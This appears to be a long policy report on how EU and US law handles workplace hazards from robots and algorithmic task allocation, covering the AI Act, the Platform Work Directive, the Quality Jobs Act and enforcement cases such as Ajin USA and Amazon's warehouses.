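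The rider's app would probably count as high-risk, because it learns from each rider's behaviour and uses what it learns to allocate jobs. The picker's program would not, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Stan reports that most of the tools in the OECD's survey were not AI, so this exclusion could cover many tools in practice.

If the warehouse replaced the program with one that predicted each picker's best speed from past records, the new system would come under the Act, even if the target stayed at 350 items an hour and put the same strain on the picker's back. This is because the Act's coverage depends on the kind of software used, whereas a safety assessment starts from what the worker has to do.

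AI agents raise similar classification questions. An agent that builds the weekly roster from workers' performance records would be high-risk, but one that only matches shifts to the hours workers say they are free might not be.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. For employment systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

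The employer is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions only informing workers before using a high-risk system and ensuring human oversight. The Act also requires employers to:

- follow the provider's instructions and give the oversight role to people with suitable training and authority
- monitor how the system works, and suspend its use and tell the provider if it may present a risk
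- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. But private employers generally do not have to assess how a high-risk system affects workers' rights before using it, because that requirement mainly applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance.

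The Framework Directive still requires the employer to assess the conditions in which a task-allocation system is used. The provider, like the manufacturer of a robot arm, does not know those conditions, such as how heavy the goods are, how low the shelves are or how long the shifts last. The employer does, and if it relied on the provider's assessment alone, it would miss the hazards most likely to injure the picker.

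An employer that adapts a general-purpose AI system to evaluate staff generally also becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the developer's duties. Companies that build their own agents to schedule or rate workers could easily do this without realising, like the factory owners who install a robot themselves and don't know that this makes them the integrator.

The 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, including employment. The rules exempt most systems already on the market by that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A warehouse that buys a task-allocation system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without the high-risk duties applying. It is unclear how far routine updates to the model behind an AI agent would count as a significant change.

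### The ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software that judges from a worker's voice whether the worker sounds cheerful enough.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or heartbeat. Software that looks for frustration in the wording of an employee's emails falls outside the ban, though using it to evaluate the employee could still count as high-risk under the Act. The Platform Work Directive's ban covers any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether or not it is biometric.

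The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a camera that warns a tired truck driver remains lawful. Under the guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not allow employers to monitor staff's stress levels in general. This distinction is sensible because a fatigue alarm can prevent a particular accident, whereas a stress score mostly shows that something is wrong with the work, which the employer could find out by asking staff or looking at workloads.

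The table below applies the rules to both workers, assuming that the rider's country has implemented the Platform Work Directive.

| What the software does | Warehouse picker | Employed rider | Self-employed rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets an unsafe pace | The employer must assess and prevent the risk under the Framework Directive | The same duty, plus the ban on undue pressure | Neither directive's safety duties apply |
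| Decides alone to end the contract | The GDPR restricts this | Only a person may decide | Only a person may decide |
| Infers mood from the worker's voice | The AI Act bans it | The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive ban it | The Platform Work Directive bans it, and the AI Act probably does too |
| Evaluates performance using fixed rules | The AI Act does not apply, and the GDPR gives access to personal data | The platform must explain the system | The platform must explain the system |

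### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission wants to close some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* says the Platform Work Directive contains the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. The Quality Jobs Act could extend similar duties to conventional jobs like the picker's.

In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a directive on AI and algorithmic management at work. Pape says Parliament wanted transparency, human oversight, data protection, consultation, and safeguards for workers' autonomy and mental health. Parliament can ask for a law but cannot formally propose one. Agence Europe (2026), a news agency that covers the EU, reports that the Commission replied on 10 March 2026 without committing itself, and that a parliamentary source called the answer "real doublespeak".

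The Commission was already consulting the "social partners", the European organisations of unions and employers. Twelve unions and 22 employers' organisations answered the first consultation, which ended in January 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists algorithmic management first among five subjects, and gives the aims as making automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. After the second consultation closed on 28 September, the social partners could have chosen to negotiate their own agreement.

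The Commission put psychosocial hazards under a safety and health heading, separate from algorithmic management, and this separation could matter for the picker. Pape says the Commission could also address ergonomic risks under that heading. A picking target set by software creates both kinds of risk. If the chapter on algorithmic management covers only transparency and monitoring, and the safety chapter does not mention software, employers may still fail to connect algorithmic management with safety.

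The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding legislation. Its demands (ETUC, 2025) would make employers disclose how their AI works and what effects it has, involve unions in decisions to deploy it, and let workers challenge and overturn its decisions. The confederation welcomed the second consultation for choosing the right issues but said the proposals were not ambitious enough, in a statement also published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. The confederation was particularly worried that the Commission might choose non-legislative measures.

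BusinessEurope, which represents employers, told the Commission that job quality in Europe is generally good. It warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and that new measures could undermine negotiations between unions and employers. Employers can also point out that the Framework Directive, the GDPR and the AI Act already apply to the same software. The Commission has said it could use the new law to clarify how these rules fit together, which would help both employers and workers.

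Aloisi and De Stefano favour a strong law that would require employers to assess a system's risks to safety, equality and autonomy before introducing it and throughout its use. Employers would have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software they buy from vendors. Aloisi and De Stefano also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have little influence over it.

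The Framework Directive already requires employers to assess risks and consult workers, so much of this is less new than it looks. For the picker, the additions would be a right to know how the system sets and enforces targets, human review of decisions about individuals, and a clear duty to switch off a harmful system. These would also make the existing duties easier to enforce.

Demand for such rules will probably grow. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management. Nearly half of the employers surveyed distrusted AI for staffing decisions, so some might welcome rules on when to rely on it.

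Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, hoped to have the Quality Jobs Act proposal adopted in early December 2026. On 1 December, with the proposal still unpublished, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. Their demands concerned subcontracting and labour inspections and did not mention algorithms. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that the Commission had not yet confirmed whether there would be one directive or several.

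Even a strong proposal would take years to affect the picker's work. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At the same speed, the Quality Jobs Act would take effect at the end of 2031.

### The new ILO treaty on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions adopt the ILO's treaties, adopted the first international convention on decent work in the platform economy. The draft that delegates had been discussing covered pay, social security and automated systems. It would have required platforms to tell workers about these systems and to have a person review serious decisions, such as closing a worker's account.

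The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the ILO's constitution, each government must put a new convention before its legislature or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases, but the country may decline to ratify it. Conventions normally enter into force a year after two countries ratify them, so this one is unlikely to have legal effect before the second half of 2027.

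Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify the convention because it would set a global minimum for platform workers. It would probably change little for an employed rider in Italy, where the Platform Work Directive is already national law. Riders in countries with no law on platform work have more to gain, if those countries ratify it. The picker gains nothing, because the convention covers only work through platforms.

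## What happened when inspectors acted against unsafe robots and an unsafe pace of work?

An Alabama car-parts maker pleaded guilty after a robot killed one of its workers in 2016. When Washington State accused Amazon of making people work at a dangerous pace, a judge dismissed every citation. The two cases differed mainly in what the authorities had to prove. In Alabama, they only had to show that workers had entered a robot's enclosure without locking off the power, which a specific rule forbids. Washington had no rule setting a lawful pace, so the state had to prove that Amazon's pace was hazardous.

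### Robots under rules written for other machines

OSHA has no standard for robots, so its inspectors mostly rely on two that cover machinery in general. The lockout standard, issued in 1989, requires employers to have a procedure for cutting off a machine's energy during servicing, to supply locks, and to train workers to use them. Servicing includes unjamming and adjusting a machine if it could start unexpectedly and hurt someone. The standard exempts minor, routine adjustments during normal production, but only if other measures protect the worker effectively. The machine guarding standard requires a barrier or device that keeps people away from dangerous moving parts. For hazards that neither standard covers, inspectors must use the general duty clause and prove its four elements.

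OSHA can therefore act against a dangerous robot without a robotics rule. But it records each citation under the standard the employer broke, so a robot case looks like any other lockout or guarding case. To count robot citations, researchers would have to search written descriptions, as they did to count injuries.

### The death at Ajin USA

Ajin USA makes metal parts for Hyundai and Kia in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped its assembly line. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered an enclosed robot cell with three colleagues to clear the fault. A robot restarted and crushed her.

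Ajin had written lockout procedures and knew that the law required them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, its supervisors had failed to enforce them effectively for at least two years. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out the machines at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing, and supervisors did the same themselves twice. The danger and the violation were both clear without statistical evidence.

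In December 2016 OSHA cited Ajin for 23 violations and two staffing agencies for two each. The penalties came to $2,565,621, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). The total was large because OSHA treated 19 of Ajin's violations as wilful and penalised each instance separately, when it would normally group similar failures. The maximum penalty for a single wilful violation was then about $125,000. The citations covered the missing lockout, poor guarding, sharp metal edges and unshielded welding sparks. The staffing agencies, one of which had hired Elsea, had not ensured that their workers had locks.

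David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, also blamed the pace of production. He said Hyundai and Kia set targets so high that their suppliers' staff often worked six or seven days a week, and that he had warned the companies' managers about this in Korea in 2015. Pressure to restart the line may explain why supervisors ignored the procedure, but none of the violations OSHA announced concerned the pace of production.

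In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the lockout standard. A federal court imposed a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. It put the company on probation for three years, under a safety plan with an outside auditor, weekly lockout inspections and a way for workers to report concerns anonymously. Prosecutors could bring the charge only because OSHA had a lockout standard. The Act makes it a crime to cause an employee's death by wilfully breaking a specific standard or regulation, but not by breaching the general duty clause.

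### Penalties that waited for a quorum

Ajin contested the civil penalties before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that hears appeals against OSHA citations. One of its judges upheld most of the violations in February 2023 and set the penalties at more than $1.3 million. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) lists 51 original violations, 48 of them wilful. That is far more than OSHA announced in 2016, perhaps because the department counted separate instances differently.

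The department announced that Ajin would pay, but three weeks later the Commission's members agreed to review the decision. OSHRC's *Briefing Notice* asked whether the judge was right to rely on the criminal plea when calling some violations wilful, and whether others should have been reduced from wilful to serious. It also asked whether the judge had applied the right legal test to Ajin's claim that OSHA was biased against Korean employers. The penalty amount was also open to review.

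The Commission then lost the ability to decide cases. It has three seats and needs two members for a quorum, and by March 2025 it had gone nearly two years without a quorum, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Its last member left that April. The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October, but National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explains that one commissioner cannot issue decisions alone. The Commission began and ended June 2026 with the same 36 cases, one of which had been waiting since October 2021, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026).

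Employers do not have to pay the fine or fix the hazard while a case is under review, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). The first stage has also slowed, with judges now taking more than two years over an appeal, up from less than 18 months in 2015, although they have fewer than half as many cases. The criminal sentence for the 2016 death took four years, and the civil penalties are probably still not final unless Ajin and the department have settled.

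### Japan's rule after a death in 1981

Japan responded to an early robot death by writing a rule for robots. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, climbed over a safety fence to work on a robot that was still running. Opening the gate in the fence would have cut the power. The robot's arm pushed him into a grinding machine and killed him.

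Japan's labour ministry amended its safety regulations in 1983. Employers had to keep people away from operating robots with a fence or equivalent measure, and specially train anyone who programmed or inspected the robots. Before an inspection or repair, they had to stop the robot and lock its start switch, or take a similar precaution such as posting a sign. Japan later eased the fence requirement for robots that a risk assessment shows to be safe beside people.

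American inspectors can require much the same under the general standards, so the lack of a specific rule for robots probably matters less than whether supervisors enforce lockout. Urada and Elsea each entered a robot's enclosure to deal with a fault while the robot could still move.

### Washington measures the pace

Washington State runs its own safety programme. Voters repealed its ergonomics rule in 2003, so its inspectors had to use the state's version of the general duty to act against an unsafe pace of work. *Amazon on trial*, a collection of documents and press coverage from the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center, gives the dates and fines.

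| Amazon warehouse | Citation issued | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 4 May 2021 | $7,000 |
| Sumner | 1 December 2021 | $7,000 |
| DuPont (second citation) | 19 January 2022 | $7,000 |
| Kent | 9 March 2022 | $60,000 |

The state fined Amazon more at Kent because it classed the violation there as wilful, arguing that the earlier citations had made the company aware of the hazard.

Inspectors needed a court order to finish collecting evidence at Kent. They walked around and interviewed workers in September 2021, then returned in December after negotiating with Amazon over what they could record. Amazon refused to allow electronic monitors, so the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries obtained an order that barred Amazon from interfering and allowed experts to gather the data. The third visit took place in January.

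The investigators used video cameras and monitors to measure how workers stooped, lifted, reached and twisted. Over three days they observed more than 50 people doing 12 tasks, including unloading trucks and packing envelopes. They judged that ten of the 12 tasks created a serious hazard to the back, shoulders, wrists or knees, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). About 40% of the workers surveyed said they had pushed through pain in the previous week, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it.

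The department suggested remedies such as height-adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each process. Amazon denied that its pace of work was linked to its injury rates.

### Fixing hazards during the appeal

Under Washington law an employer must correct a hazard while it appeals, unless it obtains a stay. Amazon argued that complying at Kent would mean redesigning most of a warehouse of about 1.1 million square feet before the state had proved anything. In the *Declaration of Richard Goggins* (2023), a state ergonomist denied this. Goggins had agreed on reasonable interim measures with employers in earlier cases, including UPS and Amazon itself at DuPont, and offered to do the same at Kent.

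The argument mattered because the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2023) expected the case to reach the state's Supreme Court, with no final order for at least four years. A stay would have let Amazon do almost nothing about the hazards during that time.

Amazon sued in federal court, arguing that having to make changes before its appeal was heard violated due process. In March 2023 Judge John Coughenour rejected the claim. According to GlobeSt, he found that the state was justified in requiring changes that soon because it had judged the conditions unsafe and because Amazon had not told its workers about the appeal. He held that notifying workers matters because it gives the people most affected a chance to be heard.

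The ruling upheld a protection that Ajin's workers did not have under federal law. That protection is weaker in practice when the remedy is vague. An employer told to fit a guard can do so the same week, but the citations let Amazon choose among possible changes, and the company said it was already doing many of the things the state wanted. The state appeals board had refused a stay at DuPont in July 2021, yet inspectors cited the same warehouse again six months later.

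### Why the pace case failed

The hearing began in July 2023 before a judge of the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, the state agency that reviews safety citations. According to The Columbian's *Trial pits Amazon against WA in warehouse worker safety showdown*, the department proposed new equipment and a formal job rotation programme but did not say which changes Amazon had to make. Amazon called the proposals "tremendously disruptive" and asked for the citations to be dismissed.

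In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four, including the wilful one. He found that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme and that the state was "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). In Amazon's summary, reported by Insurance Journal, the state lacked evidence that the pace was hazardous.

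The department therefore had Amazon's injury records, which showed that many people got hurt in its warehouses, and the measurements at Kent, which showed that particular tasks strained the body. But the judge wanted proof that those tasks were causing those injuries.

Ergonomists can calculate how pace affects some kinds of strain. NIOSH's lifting equation, a common tool for two-handed lifts, starts from 23 kilograms, the most it recommends lifting in ideal conditions. It then reduces that limit for anything that makes the lift harder, such as a long reach, a twist or a low shelf. One of the reductions depends only on how often the worker lifts. For work that lasts between two and eight hours, it has these effects:

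| Lifts per minute | Frequency factor | Recommended limit if all else is ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.3 kg |
| 2 | 0.65 | 15.0 kg |
| 4 | 0.45 | 10.4 kg |
| 6 | 0.27 | 6.2 kg |

Lifting two 12-kilogram boxes a minute is within the limit, but lifting four a minute exceeds it. A program that raised the target from 120 boxes an hour to 240 would create the hazard even if the boxes and shelves stayed the same.

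However, the limit describes risk across a whole workforce, so it cannot show whether a particular person's back problem came from lifting at work, an old injury or moving furniture at home. The equation also does not cover shifts longer than eight hours or small items picked with one hand. Much of Amazon's work therefore requires methods that rely more on the ergonomist's judgement, which a defence expert can challenge.

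Injury counts are weak evidence about a single task in a single building because the numbers are small. Suppose 30 people do a job in which 5 in 100 would normally be injured each year, or 1.5 expected injuries. If a faster pace doubled the risk, there would be about three, but three or more would also happen by chance in nearly one year in five with no added risk. Injuries are even harder to attribute when workers move between jobs, because a strain that builds over months can't be traced to a single task.

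The same doubling is easy to detect in a larger group. If 15 injuries were expected among 300 people doing the job across ten warehouses, chance alone would produce 30 less than once in a thousand years. Amazon has enough warehouses to make that comparison, and it holds the injury records, scan times and job assignments, while the state had inspected three sites. Amazon's internal Project Soteria studies linked speed to injuries, but they did not become widely known until Senate staff published the studies' findings in December 2024, five months after the ruling.

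The judge's decision isn't unreasonable on its own terms. An employer is entitled to know what it did wrong, and it can't work out from a list of suggestions how many boxes an hour the law allows. But the standard of proof favours large employers, because the tasks that most clearly strain workers may be done by too few people at any one site to produce a convincing number of injuries.

The department petitioned the full board to review the ruling. According to The Bulletin, the department argued that it had proved Amazon could reduce injuries, and that none of its earlier cases had involved injuries on anything like this scale. In October 2024, the board declined to review the ruling. The department then said it would appeal to a superior court, which would use the record from the 2023 hearing, so evidence that came out later, including any of the Soteria material not already in that record,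 would not strengthen the state's case.

Washington had issued more citations in the meantime. In 2023 it fined Amazon $85,800 for a wilful violation at Spokane, according to GeekWire's *WA state regulators cite Amazon for willful safety violations*. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* reports that workers there had filed more than 400 compensation claims for musculoskeletal disorders in the three years since the warehouse opened. The department also accused Amazon of making delivery drivers at Sumner load their vans too fast. Amazon disputed the Spokane allegations and objected that the state was calling its conduct wilful on the basis of citations still under appeal. A judge later dismissed those citations, which strengthened Amazon's objection.

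### Ten federal cases and one settlement

Federal OSHA began inspecting Amazon warehouses in July 2022 and eventually cited ten, in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Florida, Illinois, Colorado and Idaho. It used the general duty clause because it had no ergonomics standard to apply. The main citation at each site carried a penalty of $15,625, the maximum at the time for a serious violation.

Inspectors directly criticised the pace of work at Amazon's warehouse in Aurora, Colorado. Their letter described workers under "immense pressure to meet pace of work and production quotas" and at risk of injury as a result (Tabachnik, *Amazon to pay fine, institute safety measures at Colorado warehouses*). Some of the jobs they criticised were much slower than picking. GlobeSt reports that staff packed 70 boxes an hour, a fifth of Amazon's usual picking target of 350 items, but for up to 11 hours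 a day. A pace that is easy with paperbacks can be dangerous with heavy boxes, so one legal limit on items per hour would not suit both.

The Commission's judges were due to hear the ten cases between January and June 2025. A judge had already ruled that OSHA could seek changes at Amazon warehouses across the country, which a single citation would not normally achieve. OSHA and Amazon settled in December 2024, before the hearings were due to start.

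OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* kept one citation and withdrew the rest. That citation concerned a television-sorting job in Waukegan, Illinois, where Amazon had not sufficiently implemented its own policies on team lifts, pallet jacks and a technique for tilting and sliding heavy items. OSHA reclassified it as "low gravity" but raised the penalty to $145,000, nearly ten times the original. This was about 93% of the combined penalties for the ten main citations, so the government gave up very little money. It gave up more on substance, because Amazon admitted nothing and no judge ruled on the pace of work.

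Amazon also agreed to run an ergonomics programme at all its warehouses under federal OSHA's jurisdiction. Each site must have an ergonomics lead and a written risk assessment, updated every year and whenever a change to a job increases the risk. Amazon must train staff, let them raise concerns anonymously, and test engineering controls that could work at many sites. Much of the text requires Amazon to "continue" what it was already doing. The company emphasised this, saying that nothing in the agreement directed it to adopt new safety controls.

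The agreement contains no limit on work rate and no clause on quotas, idle time or discipline for being slow. Its list of ergonomic hazards includes "performing the same or similar tasks repetitively", which covers repetition but not the system that sets how often workers repeat a movement. A careful site lead could still decide that a higher target is a change that increases risk and reassess the job, but nothing requires Amazon to treat it that way.

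The agreement does include software as a protection. Amazon reported that it had deployed algorithms that direct workers to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where lifting is easiest. At a warehouse in New Jersey, a program shows workers which aisles have space, so they spend less time rearranging shelves.

OSHA inspectors may also enter the ten cited sites without a warrant to check the programme. OSHA and Amazon meet twice a year to discuss injury trends and, where relevant to new controls, combined injury data for particular jobs. Washington lacked persuasive job-level evidence of this kind. Amazon does not have to publish the data.

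In exchange, OSHA agreed to handle most complaints about strain by email. It sends Amazon a notice, and the company has two weeks to describe its assessments and controls. If the answer satisfies OSHA, it does not inspect or issue a citation. OSHA can skip this process after a death, a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, or if there is imminent danger or retaliation. Overuse injuries seldom lead to any of these, so most complaints about them will go through the email process.

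*US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures* presents the deal as a benefit for several hundred thousand workers. It was probably better than a trial. Washington State had just lost a similar case, and an OSHA victory could have sat for years before a Commission without a quorum, with Amazon free to change nothing. But the settlement left unresolved whether the federal general duty covers an unsafe work rate, so the next inspector will have to argue the point from the beginning.

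The agreement lasts two years from its signing on 18 December 2024, so it expires this month unless the parties have extended it. Either party could end it after the first year. The settlement did not affect a separate investigation by federal prosecutors in New York into whether Amazon had hidden its true injury rates.

### Fines under the quota laws

California imposed a larger penalty under its quota law, without proof of injury. In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner issued Amazon two citations totalling $5.9 million, for warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The Commissioner counted 59,017 violations over about five months, at $100 each, mainly for failing to give workers written descriptions of their quotas. Amazon appealed.

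The fine was about 40 times the federal settlement. An investigator only had to show that workers faced discipline for falling behind and had not received the required notice. Amazon argues that comparing workers with their peers does not create a quota, and the case could still fail if a judge agrees. But a judge can decide that from documents and testimony about the company's practices, without having to determine what caused a worker's back pain.

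Washington's first citations under its own law, in April 2025, combined both approaches. They went to a Safeway distribution centre in Auburn that often tracked workers' breaks and movements to the minute. Its quotas changed throughout the day, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025). The law requires an updated written description each time a quota changes, which gives employers a reason to change quotas less often.

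The department fined Safeway $15,000 for employment violations, including failing to provide quota descriptions and disciplining workers under illegal quotas. It added $11,700 for two safety violations. The quotas left no time to use the toilet outside scheduled breaks, and produce workers had to load pallets by hand at a pace that involved rapid, heavy lifting. Safeway appealed all of it. The department can probably use records to defend its findings on paperwork and toilet time, but for the lifting it must again prove that the pace was a serious hazard, which it failed to do against Amazon.

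New York began a major investigation only recently. In October 2026 a coalition of unions and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). In early November the department opened an inquiry into JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. The foundation funds the union's campaign, so its account is partisan. Workers at JFK8 say that Amazon has sidestepped the state's quota law and ignored its newer law on preventing strain injuries. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, developed a locked finger after repeatedly reaching into metal shelves and could not work for nearly a year and a half.

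The newer law may prove more useful because an inspector can cite an employer for skipping the required job evaluations without first proving that any job is dangerous.

### Monitoring cases in France and Germany

European regulators have mostly challenged warehouse tracking as a privacy problem. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse operator, Amazon France Logistique, €32 million. The CNIL objected to three measures taken from workers' scanners. One flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and pauses of ten minutes or more.

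The CNIL considered it excessive to measure interruptions so precisely, because workers might have to justify every short break. It also objected that Amazon kept the data on each worker for 31 days, when a weekly summary would have been enough to plan work and training. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

A German case had the opposite outcome. The data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop continuously collecting performance data at its warehouse in Winsen. In February 2023 an administrative court in Hanover overturned the order, accepting that the company needed the data to manage its logistics and give workers objective feedback. It is therefore unsettled whether European privacy law allows minute-by-minute tracking.

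Even a successful privacy case may not slow the pace of work. Amazon could delete its records of short pauses and keep the same target of 350 items an hour. It would, however, find it harder to discipline someone for a few minutes of idle time, and the threat of discipline is part of why people hurry. But deleting the records would also deprive researchers and inspectors of detailed data they need to show that the pace injures people. Summaries that do not identify individuals would preserve most of that evidence.

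### Making pace easier to prove

Lockout is easy to enforce because OSHA considered the evidence on unexpected start-ups and wrote a rule in 1989, so inspectors no longer have to prove in each case that a robot with its power on can kill. In cases about pace, they have to prove each time that the work is harmful, against an employer that can afford its own experts.

California has moved part of the way towards a rule. Since 1997 its repetitive motion standard has applied when, within 12 months, doctors diagnose repetitive motion injuries in more than one employee doing the identical task. The employer must then evaluate the job, correct it as far as feasible, and train the workers. The measures to consider include job rotation, work pacing and breaks. Two diagnoses are much easier to show than a statistical excess of injuries, but the work must also be the predominant cause, so some of the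 argument over causation remains.

A 2023 law lets Washington State write ergonomics rules again, for one high-risk industry at a time. A rule for warehouses could use a table of weights and lifting frequencies like NIOSH's, and require any employer above the limits to redesign the job or slow it down. The rule would be crude, because some employers would have to change jobs that had hurt nobody. The lockout standard is crude in the same way, since most people who enter a live robot cell come out unharmed.

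## Did the bodies that watch for new workplace risks see these ones coming?

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, described cobots as part of an emerging risk in 2005, when few factories had them. It warned about algorithmic management in 2018, when large warehouses already relied on it. EU-OSHA didn't tell employers exactly what to change in either warning, and it has so far published little about AI agents.

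Warnings like these come from emerging-risk observatories, which look for hazards too new to show up clearly in injury statistics. The observatories publish their findings so that governments and employers can act earlier, but they cannot inspect workplaces or order changes.

### How an observatory looks ahead

The EU's safety strategy for 2002 to 2006 called on EU-OSHA to set up a risk observatory, which published its first forecast in November 2005. For that forecast, Flaspöler, Reinert and Brun (2005), in *Expert forecast on emerging physical risks related to occupational safety and health*, used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see how the group answered, and then answer again. They invited 137 experts and received 66 usable questionnaires from 14 European countries and the United States. Over three rounds, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they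 agreed that each risk was both new and increasing. Only 20 of them had enough experience to answer the part on machinery, which included these risks:

| Risk | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Complex technology and controls cause mental and emotional strain | 4.35 | 0.81 |
| New electronic technologies, such as "safe robots", bring new risks | 3.72 | 0.75 |
| Automation increases accidents in maintenance and production | 3.50 | 1.05 |
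| Automation leaves repetitive, monotonous work that causes musculoskeletal disorders and stress | 3.35 | 1.42 |

The experts disagreed most about monotonous work. With only 20 answers, the standard error of the average for that risk is 1.42/√20, or about 0.3, so the order of the last three risks means little. Mental strain clearly ranked highest among the machinery risks.

Scenarios suit questions that depend on politics and the economy as well as technology. Stacey, Ellwood and colleagues (2018), in *Foresight on new and emerging occupational safety and health risks*, wrote four for 2025, called Evolution, Transformation, Exploitation and Fragmentation. They developed these by scanning for trends, interviewing and surveying experts, and holding workshops. The scenarios differ in how much money goes into digital technology and skills, and in how far governments, managers and the public support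 the technology's use. A government can test a planned policy by asking whether it would work in all four. The study also listed particular risks that can be checked against what happened, though the scenarios themselves can't be because they were not forecasts.

EU-OSHA also surveys employers about every five years. Its European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER) questions the person who knows most about safety at each workplace. *ESENER 2024* covered more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries. According to EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns*, 43% of workplaces covered digital technology in their risk assessments. Among those using such technology, 35% had consulted workers about its effects on safety and health, up from 24% in 2019. These figures rely on employers' own accounts. An employer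 could truthfully answer yes to the question about risk assessments after checking the height of its office screens, without looking at the program that sets its warehouse pickers' targets. OSH Pulse, a separate survey of workers, partly makes up for this.

Literature reviews bring together published research, so they can explain a risk but rarely anticipate it. The 2005 forecast used one to add detail on five of the risks the experts had identified.

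### Which warnings proved right

The most accurate warning concerned warehouses. Stacey and colleagues wrote that automation could leave people doing very repetitive tasks at a pace set by a robot, increasing the risk of strain injuries, and named warehousing as a sector where jobs were becoming extremely specialised. Burtch and colleagues found a rise in non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, which fits this warning. However, their data start in 2016, so the harm had probably begun before the warning came out. The 2005 experts had rated a version of the same risk, but it came last among the machinery risks and was not marked as urgent.

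The observatory was also right that maintenance would remain dangerous. Most of the robot deaths Layne found in the United States happened during maintenance. This was easy to predict, though, since Kenji Urada had died during robot maintenance in Japan in 1981. The 2005 item also predicted that automation would increase accidents, but most later studies found that injuries fell in places that adopted more robots.

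The 2005 warning about mental strain from complex technology seems to have had little effect on employers. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, found that workplaces assessing robots still tend to focus on physical safety and overlook psychosocial risks. One reason may be that the warning was vague. The forecast gave examples, such as joysticks in earth-moving machinery and computer-aided surgery, but no figure an inspector could check.

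A follow-up review, *The human-machine interface as an emerging risk*, could have made the warning more precise. In it, Flaspöler, Hauke and colleagues examined whether complex controls harm the people who use them. But they mainly considered machinery, gave little space to computer interfaces, and left musculoskeletal disorders to other studies, so they were unlikely to notice software that injures people by making them move faster. They also saw some evidence that the spread of complex machines was slowing, but annual robot installations rose steeply in the following decade.

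The 2005 forecast covered cobots early but did not identify the main technical problem. Researchers had to work out how hard a robot may safely hit someone's chest before people could work beside these machines. The forecast's short passage on cobots instead described cameras that would distinguish the worker from the robot and the product. Most cobots that work without a fence now rely on limits to force and pressure.

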